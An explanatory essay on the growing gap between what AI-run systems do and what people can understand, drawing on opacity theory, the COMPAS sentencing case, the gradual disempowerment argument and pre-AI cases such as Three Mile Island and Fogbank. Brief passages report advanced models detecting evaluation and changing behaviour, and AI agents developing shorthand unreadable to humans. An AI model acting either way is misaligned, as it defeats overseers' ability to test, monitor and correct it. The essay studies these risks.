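# The widening gap between AI-run systems and human comprehension

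## What does it mean to understand the systems that run society?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now generate scientific hypotheses, write software, trade shares, route freight and draft contracts. They often do this work well, and often nobody can fully explain how. The *comprehension gap* is the difference between what AI-run systems do or produce and how much of it people can collectively understand.

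Penicillin and lithium both help patients, but only penicillin's mechanism is well understood. Penicillin kills bacteria by stopping them from building sound cell walls. Because pharmacologists know this, and know that viruses have no cell walls, they can dismiss a claim that it cures influenza without running a trial. Trials have shown that lithium steadies the mood of many people with bipolar disorder, but nobody has a complete account of how. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, note that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without such an account. When something changes, such as the dose or the kind of patient, researchers can reason from penicillin's mechanism, but for lithium they mostly have to rely on another trial.

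### Understanding, verification, explanation, legibility

To *understand* a system is to be able to explain why it works, predict what it will do when conditions change, and challenge claims about it. *Verification* establishes that a result or system meets a stated standard, whether or not anyone can explain why. The lithium trials were verification, and so is a computer's check of a *formal proof*, which is written in a language that lets software test every step. For example, computers have checked the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but no human yet understands it.

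Heidari and Mohseni, a machine-learning researcher and a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, want scientific papers to distinguish between verifying a finding and understanding it. A finding is verified once researchers have checked it by methods their field accepts. It is understood only when people in the field can explain, defend and contest it. Under their proposal, any paper reporting a result found by AI would have to state whether a human can explain why the result holds. They also limit their claims about verification. Replicating an experiment shows that a result is robust. Checking a formal proof shows that the conclusion follows, provided the formal version captures what the mathematicians meant and the checking software is sound.

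An *explanation* is an account of why something happened, and it can be false. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan and the software displays a message that the applicant's income was too low. This is a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the output that a tool, or the model itself, produces afterward. It is a *faithful explanation* only if the model actually turned down the loan because of income. If the model relied on the applicant's postcode instead, the applicant has an explanation but does not understand the decision, and is arguably worse off than with no explanation, because there now seems to be nothing left to ask.

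*Legibility* is the extent to which the people who must govern a system or live under it can read and check it. Its opposite is *opacity*. A system is opaque to a person or group if they cannot know or follow how it works, whether because it is secret or too complex.

Understanding a system takes more than a good explanation of one output. Tallam (2026), in *The Khipu Problem*, considers an AI system that refuses a request after drawing on several databases, tools and rules. To judge whether the refusal was right, a reviewer has to find out which records the system could see, on whose authority it acted, whether a person should have approved the step, and whether the software changed between the draft decision and the final one. The reviewer cannot learn any of this from the text of the refusal. The paper's title refers to the knotted cords on which the Inca kept records, which have outlasted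 the institution that could read them. Tallam, who works for the company Kamiwaza AI, asks readers to imagine an organisation that has every prompt, log and approval on file but nobody who can say which of them belonged to which decision.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own. An agent is auditable if investigators can reconstruct what it did, and legible if they can understand it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) sets a stricter standard, that citizens must be able to recognise, anticipate and navigate the way an institution governs them. They can learn to do so only if its rules and terms remain stable for long enough.

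### What a community has to keep

Heidari and Mohseni split understanding into three abilities and ask whether a community, rather than any one person, has them. *Comprehension* is the ability to explain a claim, its assumptions, the method behind it and its limits. *Critical assessment* is the ability to challenge the claim and, if necessary, reject it. *Capability retention* is the ability to keep doing the work without depending entirely on a particular AI system.

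People may be able to explain a system's decisions, catch its errors or do its work without being able to do all three. The staff of a tax office that uses AI to assess returns, for example, might be able to explain how the software arrived at each bill but lack the expertise to spot a wrong one. Or they might spot wrong bills reliably but be unable to assess returns themselves if the supplier shut the service down.

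Heidari and Mohseni, who write about science rather than tax, think that comprehension of AI-generated results often remains feasible, but that heavy reliance on AI more readily weakens the other two abilities. They cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people learned a new programming library. Those who used AI assistance understood the concepts less well and were worse at debugging, and they saved no significant time. The experiment tested individuals on one kind of task, so it doesn't show whether a whole profession would lose its skills in the same way. That would happen over a longer time scale, since each generation has to teach the next, and an archive of correct results does not replace that teaching.

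All three abilities are useful in practice because they let a community anticipate, diagnose and correct failures, including failures of the systems it relies on. An AI system that is more accurate than any human researcher may not stay accurate in a new domain. To find out, people need a check that does not depend entirely on that system.

### "Nobody understands it"

The claim that nobody understands a system can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

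People who say that nobody understands a system may mean that no individual understands all of it. This is true of almost any large system, and was true long before AI. Few physicists can derive the results that their instruments rely on, and few researchers work out by hand what their statistical software computes. But the knowledge exists, spread among toolmakers and other specialists, and a physicist who doubts a reading can ask them. Philosophers use the term *epistemic dependence* for relying on what others know without being able to check it oneself.

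They may mean that no group understands the system. Even if everyone who works on it pooled what they know, they would still have no full account of why it works. Lithium is an example. The idea of group understanding needs care, because it can be used to credit people with knowledge that none of them has. Heidari and Mohseni adopt Boyd's warning that the phrase is empty if no member has to grasp anything. They therefore count a community as understanding something only when its human members between them understand its parts, and the community as a whole can check and contest the result.

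Or they may mean that no person could understand it, however long they studied and whoever taught them. This is a claim about the limits of human minds, and the fact that nobody understands the system now is weak evidence for it. A result that still baffles everyone after a month may be in textbooks thirty years later. Supporting the claim requires a reason to think study would not help, such as the system having too many interacting parts for anyone to survey.

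The comprehension gap can also widen when people are capable of understanding every finding. Heidari and Mohseni point out that if AI produces verified findings faster than researchers can absorb them, the share that anyone understands will fall. A field that receives a thousand findings a month will fall behind even if researchers could understand any one of them with a year of work.

### Who reads whom

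The political scientist James C. Scott made *legibility* a term of political theory in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), where it refers to how readily state officials can read society. His summary in Cato Unbound, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), uses the example of a road in Connecticut between Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it takes them to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Several other towns have their own roads to Durham, which their residents also call the Durham Road. These names work for residents but wouldn't work for an ambulance dispatcher, so the road appears on state maps as Route 77.

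Governments did much the same to personal names. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no permanent surname. When Florence attempted a census in 1427 to better manage its revenue and manpower, a third of households in the city, where the state was closest, declared a second name, compared with a tenth in the countryside.

Officials sometimes changed a thing to make it easier to understand. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony began by counting only the saleable timber in a forest. Then they replanted with a single species, all of one age, in straight rows, so that the timber would be easy to count. Yields were steady for nearly a century. After that the soil lost its fertility, and the uniform stands proved far more vulnerable to disease and storms. The foresters' tables had left out the undergrowth, deadfall and animal life, which had been building the soil.

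With AI-run systems the direction reverses, and citizens, officials, judges and scientists are now the ones trying to read the state, the economy and science. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) calls a government that people can read in this way the "scrutable state". On its account, complexity had made government harder to scrutinise well before AI, and administrative law came to accept proper procedure as a substitute for comprehension. AI could restore some of what was lost, for instance by making it easier for the public to take part in rulemaking. More AI in government therefore does not necessarily make it less legible.

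Scott's examples also apply in reverse, when people try to understand the systems that govern them. Whether a system is legible depends on who is reading it, and a log that an engineer reads easily may mean nothing to the person whose benefits the system stopped. Legibility also has drawbacks. A government that insisted on rules simple enough for everyone to read might remove something useful, as the foresters did.

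### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known argument that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system seizing power. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces their part in running it. The published conference version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), is a position paper, so it argues for a view and does not report experiments.

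Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies and states serve people tolerably well. The first is that people steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting. The second is that the systems depend on people to run, so whoever is in charge has to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second influence is stronger, and that it goes unnoticed because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

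The claim that economies and states serve people because they depend on people rests partly on measurement and partly on history. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and labour's share of GDP had stayed near 60% for over a century when the argument was made. Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. *Rentier states*, which are funded by oil revenue or similar income, have less need to listen to their citizens. The figures show that people are central to the economy, but it is an interpretation that the economy serves them for that reason, though the historical cases support it. Even the harshest past regimes needed human police and soldiers, so no case on record shows what happens when the need for people disappears.

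The argument's next step is that AI removes the need for human involvement. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person must decide when to use it, whereas AI systems can increasingly do both. Firms that keep close human oversight would lose ground to firms that do not, and states would face the same pressure from rival states. Algorithms already handle some trading, logistics and product recommendation, and AI already drafts contracts and analyses legal documents, but the extension to nearly all work, and to the police and the army, is a forecast.

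Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee closely, and they describe a mild and a severe outcome for the economy. In the mild one, people stay rich in absolute terms while labour's share of output falls towards zero. Economic activity increasingly goes into computations that people cannot understand, for purposes unrelated to human interests. GDP keeps growing throughout, so people get no warning from the usual statistics. In the severe outcome, markets become too fast for human participants and too complex for them to understand, and people can neither make informed economic decisions nor regulate effectively. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

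In the mild outcome for the state, elections and parliaments remain. Politicians still pass laws, but they turn to AI systems for advice on what to pass, how to word it and what the existing law is. Citizens find decisions harder to understand and therefore harder to criticise. People can question a human official, but an AI system's decision process might be too complex for meaningful human review, and any review that does happen might depend on more AI. In the severe outcome, AI systems write regulations to suit machines, and citizens cannot navigate them without an AI's help.

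That last predicament resembles one that Scott describes in the Cato Unbound essay. In the film *Witness*, a detective has to find a boy among the Amish, who have no telephones and share a small number of surnames. The detective can't find him without a local guide, and a guide can easily mislead an outsider who has no other source of directions. A citizen who can read the law only through an AI system depends on that system in the same way and is as easy to mislead.

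AI-run systems could become harder to understand without anyone intending it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), following Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, describes how AI agents that work together are likely to settle on compressed signals, conventions and shorthand, which make coordination more efficient but also make the agents' messages harder for people to read. If this became widespread, it could erode democratic accountability over time.

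All the claims about lost comprehension in *Gradual Disempowerment* are conjectures, which Kulveit and colleagues word with "might" and "may". They do not measure how well people comprehend law or markets today, but they suggest using the complexity of legislation as a rough proxy for how much of it people can follow.

The argument is that people who cannot follow a system also cannot notice when it drifts away from their interests, object to the drift, or repair it. In Heidari and Mohseni's terms, noticing requires comprehension, objecting requires critical assessment, and repair requires retained capability. Kulveit and colleagues write that the process may disable the usual means of changing course and may cause harms that people cannot easily recognise in advance. Heidari and Mohseni, citing them, say more bluntly that a society that acts on the world without understanding it cannot recognise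 or correct its own mistakes. Part of this is true by definition, because understanding includes the ability to challenge claims. Neither work tests the empirical question of how much damage people could detect from results alone, without understanding the mechanism.

Finally, Kulveit and colleagues argue that one system will not correct the failures of another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on lobbying. If the state supports people whose labour has lost its value, they come to depend on the state just as it depends less on their taxes. The losses compound until nobody can reverse them. This too is conjecture, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that it extends current trends but leaves out the resistance they would provoke.

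In this account, people lose influence because institutions stop needing them, rather than because they lack understanding. A population that understood its economy perfectly would still have little to bargain with if nobody required its work, taxes or military service. But comprehension affects whether people see the change coming while they can still act on it. For that reason, Kulveit and colleagues propose, among other measures, requiring AI systems, or at least their outputs, to meet a high standard of human understandability, so that people can continue to navigate law, institutions and science for themselves.

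## What makes an automated system hard to understand?

An automated system can be opaque because someone hides how it works, because the people reading it lack technical training, or because it works in a way that does not fit human reasoning. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished these three sources of opacity in *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), which covers programs that sort and rank things, such as those used for spam filtering and credit scoring. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that Burrell separated them so that people could match each one to a remedy.

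### Secrecy

A well-known example of secrecy is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Eric Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending by comparing the defendant with a group of similar people. Loomis scored high on all three risk scales. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision in ruling out probation, and imposed sentences that included six years of confinement.

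Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history that came with the scores, but not how the program weighed them. The two sides could not even agree on how COMPAS used a defendant's gender. Loomis argued that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men.

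The court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider COMPAS scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required future reports to warn judges that Northpointe keeps the method secret. The sentencing judge had said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, so the secret method probably did not lengthen Loomis's time in prison. But the justices were ruling on a tool that they could not examine. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem", and that the lawyers had few answers when the justices asked how it worked. The court had nonetheless refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. The justices could not rely on evidence of the scores' accuracy in Wisconsin either, because the state had not yet tested them on its own population.

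COMPAS was probably not hard to understand. Rost describes it as a statistical model that any trained reviewer could assess, and cites a finding that it predicted reoffending only slightly better than untrained volunteers. Abrahamson cites a study in which a model with just four inputs (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) performed as well as COMPAS.

### Lack of training

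If Northpointe had published its formula, Loomis would probably have needed a statistician to read it, and the judges might have needed one too. Abrahamson quoted Judge Richard Posner's remark that most judges are generalists who increasingly face complexities they have difficulty understanding.

This can improve without everyone learning statistics. *Reading Group Summary* (2019), a set of notes on Burrell's article from a Virginia Tech workshop, includes recommendations to teach coding and computational thinking more widely and to have auditors check code for discrimination. A defendant who can't read the formula can at least ask an auditor who does.

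### The mismatch with human reasoning

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have access to their own software and the training to read it. Their detectors register 600 million particle collisions a second, and algorithms discard all but about 100 of them. The philosopher Kathleen Creel writes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that some of the physicists considered using deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, for this job. Others called the change "a nightmare" because nobody could reconstruct why the program kept one collision and discarded another.

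Burrell attributed this kind of opacity to a mismatch between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and the way people reason. A machine-learning program contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. Optimisation, or training, changes the weights until the program makes few errors on a set of examples. "High-dimensionality" means that the program handles many quantities at once. Training usually rewards only accuracy, so the weights need not correspond to anything that people have a word for.

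One of Burrell's examples is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might explain why a figure is an 8 and not a 3 by pointing to its two closed loops. Burrell found that the network's internal units did not correspond to subtasks a person would recognise, such as detecting loops or vertical strokes.

Publishing a neural network's code would do little to help people understand it. The code tells the computer to multiply and add, and much the same code could recognise letters if someone trained the network on letters instead. The weights hold what the network has learned. Even a very small network, which passes a 20-by-20-pixel image to 25 internal units, has 10,000 weights connecting the pixels to those units. Publishing these numbers would not explain why the network produces a given output. In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) imagines finding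 the value 0.42 at neuron 456. The number means nothing to a reader because earlier calculations have mixed many inputs together.

Burrell's other example, a spam filter, is simpler. A basic filter can give each word a weight, then add up the weights of the words in a message. A reader can at least see which word each weight belongs to. But people recognise a scam by its story, such as a stranger offering a fortune in exchange for bank details, and this filter has no representation of the story, only many small contributions, often from ordinary words. The full list of weights describes the calculation exactly, but it doesn't give the sender of a blocked message a reason they could dispute. More advanced filters lose even the link to words. *Explaining Any ML Model?* (2022) points out that a filter may convert each email into a long list of numbers that have no human interpretation.

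The mismatch has persisted as the field has matured. Beisbart (2026) writes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI applications produce their outputs.

### Opaque to whom, and when?

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of the process's epistemically relevant elements. Which elements are relevant depends on the process, and sometimes on the agent. For example, one mathematician may need a particular step to accept a proof, while another finds that step too trivial to write down.

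By this definition, COMPAS was opaque to Loomis in 2016 but presumably not to its designers at Northpointe. If the company had published everything relevant, COMPAS would no longer have been opaque to any statistician who studied it.

Humphreys also defined a stronger kind of opacity, *essential* epistemic opacity, in which an agent's nature makes it impossible for the agent to know all the relevant elements of a process. Neither disclosure nor education can remove essential opacity, although a different kind of agent might not face it. Humphreys thought most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

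Creel disagrees that speed makes a system hard to understand. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to watch, but a person can examine the code and the logs afterward. The obstacle is size. A modern processor can perform a billion steps in about a second, and a person checking one step per second, without sleep, would need almost 32 years to check them. If Creel is right, even someone who checked every step might not understand how the steps work together to produce the result.

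It is less clear whether machine learning is essentially opaque. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that it is often opaque in principle, because the system determines part of its own program and people may not know which parts came from the programmers and which from the data. This explains why nobody understands a newly trained network, but it doesn't explain why studying the network wouldn't help.

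People can also sometimes get around opacity by replacing the opaque process. Humphreys gives the example of a model whose equations only a computer can solve, by brute calculation. If mathematicians found an exact solution, scientists could use that instead, and the opacity would disappear even though no one had followed the original computation.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

Setting aside secrecy and lack of training, Creel identifies three things that skilled people with full access to a system may still not know. Knowing one does not guarantee knowing the others.

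*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Large neural networks usually lack it. An engineer may be able to predict how a network will classify a photograph by tracing how thousands of artificial neurons respond to it, yet not know why the network classifies it correctly or how much each neuron contributed.

*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same mathematical model using two standard software packages. They knew what both packages were supposed to compute, but they discovered coding errors that other cosmologists had missed only by comparing the results.

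*Run transparency* is knowledge of how a program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by high-altitude balloons and corrupt their data, a fault nobody could find by reading the program.

Risk scores like those in the Loomis case can also have flaws that only run transparency would reveal. If police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same crime, a score that counts prior arrests will carry over the bias. The formula and the code might both look unobjectionable, so a defendant would need to know how officials collected the data and what the software did with it to find the problem. A court that ordered Northpointe to disclose only its formula would therefore not have given defendants all the information they needed.

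### Volume and speed of change

A system can be public and written in plain code that trained readers could follow, yet still go unread because it is too large or changes too fast. By early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. Rost argues that the agency can review any one of them, but that reviewing them all strains a regulator that is losing staff. If the FDA concentrates on the riskiest devices, the others go without close review.

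Rapid change causes a similar problem. Suppose an auditor needs three weeks to work through a benefits agency's software, and the supplier updates it every two weeks. Each finished audit describes a version that the agency no longer runs. Under Humphreys's definition, a process that was transparent to the auditor in March may be opaque to the same auditor in April.

Rost treats excessive volume as a development of Burrell's mismatch. But there is good reason to count volume and speed of change as a fourth source, because more readers and more time would solve the FDA's problem, while a thousand people might study a neural network's weights for a year and understand it no better. The boundary is not sharp, since a single program can be too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. The fourth source could also be seen as a shortage of staff. Still, unlike the other three, it calls for slowing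 down the changes or hiring more people to follow them.

### Why one remedy does not replace another

A benefits agency might refuse a claim based on the output of a neural network that its supplier keeps secret and updates every two weeks. A court could end the secrecy by ordering the supplier to disclose the network, but the claimant would receive a file of numbers. Even a claimant with a degree in machine learning, who could run the network and confirm that it produced the refusal, would not know why it did so.

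The agency could deal with the mismatch by replacing the network with a simple score based on ten questions, though this might reduce accuracy. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* calls this kind of opacity inherent to machine learning, but notes that not all algorithms are black boxes. An agency can therefore sometimes choose a method that people can follow. A simple score would not help the claimant, however, if the supplier kept the ten questions secret, as the Loomis case shows.

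Alternatively, the agency could keep the network and either use interpretability research to look for meaning in its weights or provide an explanation with each decision. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that explanations can address both lack of training and the mismatch. A plain-language explanation might well help a claimant who can't read code. But it would be post hoc, and the claimant couldn't tell whether it faithfully described how the network made the decision.

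Slower updates would give auditors time to finish, but would not make the weights any easier to interpret. The Wisconsin court warned that risk scores must be adjusted constantly as populations change, so updating a tool less often may also make it less accurate. The FDA's partial solution is to approve a range of changes to a device in advance, without reviewing each change within that range. Reviewers then have to understand the limits on what may change, but not every version.

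Secrecy is sometimes justified. If an email provider published the details of its spam filter, spammers could write messages that get past it.

Rost also describes how some advanced AI models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour in response. Disclosure cannot solve this problem, because an evaluator could have all the weights and training records and still not know how such a model will behave once people are using it.

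## How much did anyone understand before AI?

People relied on things they could not explain long before AI. Anyone who thinks the comprehension gap is widening needs some idea of how wide it already was. Nobody tracked its width over the decades, so the evidence has to come from economics, psychology, patent records and a few well-documented failures.

### Pencils and tin

Leonard Read, who founded a free-market think tank, argued in *I, Pencil* (1958) that no single person knows how to make an ordinary pencil. The wood came from cedars in California and Oregon. The graphite came from Ceylon, and a factory mixed it with clay from Mississippi. The erasing ingredient in the eraser was factice, a rubbery substance made from rapeseed oil and sulphur chloride. The logger knew nothing about factice, the chemist couldn't run a sawmill, and the president of the pencil company knew only a little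 more than either. Many of the people involved didn't know they were helping to make pencils, and nobody directed the whole process.

Read concluded that governments should leave people free to organise such things for themselves. Even readers who disagree could accept a narrower point from his example, that every step had someone who knew how to do it. If the erasers started to crumble, for instance, the manufacturer could ask the chemist.

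*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) had already explained how people who know so little manage to work together. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises. Manufacturers use less of it, and some switch to substitutes, which then become more expensive too, and the adjustment spreads through the economy. Hardly any of these people know why the price of tin rose, and they don't need to.

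Hayek thought that people had "stumbled upon" the price system without understanding it, and that most people guided by prices don't know why they act as they do. Much of ordinary life therefore already ran on a mechanism that nobody had designed. Hayek admired the price system because it let a society use far more knowledge than one mind can hold. Prices sometimes go badly wrong, as in market crashes. Still, a buyer who wanted to know why tin had become expensive could in principle trace the change to people who could explain their decisions.

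### The feeling of understanding

People tend not to notice how much they rely on others to understand things for them. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes a set of experiments from 2002 in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell.

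Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes, so general overconfidence doesn't explain the illusion. In two of the original experiments, the drop was about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total.

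Some of the drop may be a statistical artefact. People who give an unusually high rating the first time will tend to give a lower one the second time, whatever happens in between. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* lists this regression to the mean as a rival explanation, and notes that earlier experiments had not tested it directly. Regression to the mean doesn't readily explain why ratings for facts and film plots fell much less.

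Another explanation is that people confuse what they know with what their community knows. Wilson cites an experiment by Sloman and Rabb in which participants claimed to understand made-up phenomena better when told that scientists understood them and that the explanation was easy to get. The participants had learned nothing about the phenomena except that someone else supposedly understood them.

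Scientists may not be very different. Keil (2010) argues in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that their understanding also has gaps, and that science works anyway because they have learned to draw on what other people understand. The feeling of understanding is therefore a poor measure of how much people understood before AI. Someone who feels comfortable with modern technology may only believe, correctly or not, that an expert somewhere understands it.

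### More to learn

Experts have also had to divide the work more finely. The economist Benjamin Jones proposed that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything. Inventors can respond by studying longer or specialising, and specialists have to work in teams.

Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, tested this on US patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. Over that period, the average age at first patent rose by more than half a year per decade, inventors changed technical fields less often between patents, and teams grew. Jones also estimated how much earlier work lay behind each patent by tracing its citations back through older patents. Where patents built on more earlier work, inventors were more specialised and worked in larger teams, but, to Jones's surprise, they were hardly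 any older at their first patent.

These measures track careers, which also change for other reasons. Teams might grow because equipment costs more, for instance. *Against the Burden of Knowledge* also objects that a new theory can make old learning unnecessary. Once astronomers accepted that planets move in ellipses, nobody had to master the elaborate systems of circles used before. That surely happens, but evidently not often enough to reverse the averages in Jones's data. By the end of the century, a typical invention depended on more people than before, each of whom understood a smaller part of the field.

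### Three Mile Island

Specialists can each understand their own part of a system and still not understand what the parts will do together. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents on this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in a system with two properties. One is *interactive complexity*, which means parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. The other is *tight coupling*, which means a failure spreads before anyone has time to isolate it. A nuclear reactor has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, Perrow points out, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

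Perrow's main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. It started outside the nuclear part of the plant, when the main pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators that drew heat from the reactor. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and the backup water supply didn't arrive. Closed valves had blocked both backup lines, according to *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), a notice the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent out a week later.

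Pressure built up around the reactor, and a relief valve opened to let it out. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but according to the NRC, it stuck open while the instruments indicated that it had shut. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve no longer had the electric power that held it open.

At Three Mile Island, cooling water was pouring out through a stuck valve. The regulator's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the plant had no instrument showing how much water covered the core, so the operators relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressuriser. Because that level was high, they concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut the supply. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, 700 gallons a minute were then leaving through the stuck valve and more than 100 through another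 line, while 50 were coming in. The valve stayed open for over two hours, and about half the core melted.

Each fault was simple, and investigators later pieced together the whole sequence, but the operators had to do so in minutes, with misleading instruments. More warnings and safeguards would not necessarily have helped. Perrow argued that they add complexity and can create new kinds of accident.

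The accident at Three Mile Island may not have been beyond everyone's understanding at the time. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor by the same manufacturer, and the operators cut the water too soon, as those at Three Mile Island later did. Engineers at the manufacturer saw the danger and pressed for new instructions, but these never reached Three Mile Island. Hayek's tin users needed only a price, but the operators there needed the engineers' explanation of the danger.

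### Programs without authors

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that there might be nobody who understands a large computer program. Teams of programmers build such a system over many years, patching it as they go. By the time an organisation depends on it, most of them have moved on, and no individual or small team understands how it works. Nobody can then say what rules the system uses to reach its decisions, and people are afraid to change it much in case they break it, so it only grows.

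Forty years later the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman argued in *Overcomplicated* (2016) that this had become the normal condition of technology. Engineers add new parts to old ones instead of starting again, connect separate systems, and write exceptions for rare cases. A program that handles dates, for example, needs a rule for leap years, an exception for century years, and a further exception for those divisible by 400, such as 2000. Thousands of reasonable additions like these produce a system that even its builders can't understand as a whole. Arbesman recommended studying such systems as a field biologist studies wildlife, by collecting odd behaviours, mostly bugs, and using them to work out how the system functions.

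Both books argue from cases, and neither measures how many systems their engineers no longer understood. The year 2000 problem offers some evidence that people could still understand old systems. Many old programs stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Organisations paid programmers to go through decades of other people's code and repair it, and they mostly succeeded. The work was slow and very expensive, but programmers could still read the code other people had written.

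### Aspirin and Fogbank

Medicine has long used drugs that nobody could explain, including lithium, general anaesthetics and aspirin. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but it was 1971 before the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that promote pain and inflammation. Some prostaglandins also protect the lining of the stomach, and closely related substances help blood to clot. Vane's finding therefore explained why aspirin eases pain, upsets the stomach and makes people bleed more easily, which doctors had previously had to learn as separate facts.

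Doctors had managed for seventy years without knowing this, because they could learn what the drug did from patients and trials. US law still requires a manufacturer to show that a medicine is safe and effective, but not to explain how it works. Trials are necessary even when the mechanism is known. Drug companies used the prostaglandin research to design painkillers meant to be gentler on the stomach. Merck withdrew one of them, Vioxx, in 2004, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

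The US nuclear weapons programme lost the ability to make a material it had produced for years. The material, Fogbank, is classified and is used in the submarine-launched W76 warhead. A plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee produced it until 1989. When the programme set out to refurbish the warheads around 2000, it needed more. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the programme had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

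Engineers built a new plant to make Fogbank and followed the old process as well as they could reconstruct it, but the material didn't come out right. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that Fogbank needed, and modern purification removed it. The workers of the 1980s had a recipe that worked but didn't know it depended on the impurity, so even perfect records of what they believed they were doing might not have been enough. Solving the production problems cost $69 million, and the engineers who solved them ended up understanding Fogbank better than the people who first made it.

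### Who could still explain it

For most of what people built before AI, somebody could explain each part, or a group could have worked it out again and rebuilt it. This was true of the pencil, the reactor, most old software (given enough money) and, eventually, Fogbank. Philosophers have long asked whether it is reasonable to trust experts one cannot check, but such experts usually existed.

People relied on things that nobody fully understood long before AI. Doctors used lithium and anaesthetics without fully knowing how they worked. If Hayek was right, nobody could have rebuilt the price system from a plan, because nobody had ever held the knowledge the plan would need.

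In the medical cases, and to some extent with Fogbank, the part that nobody could explain came from nature. Chemists knew how to prepare lithium salts but couldn't explain how they affected the brain. When people had designed a mechanism, they could generally say how it was supposed to work, even if they couldn't foresee everything it would do. Mathematics had a partial exception in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer that checked more cases than any person could check by hand. They could still explain what the program was doing and why checking those cases was enough.

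## What is a proof worth if nobody can follow it?

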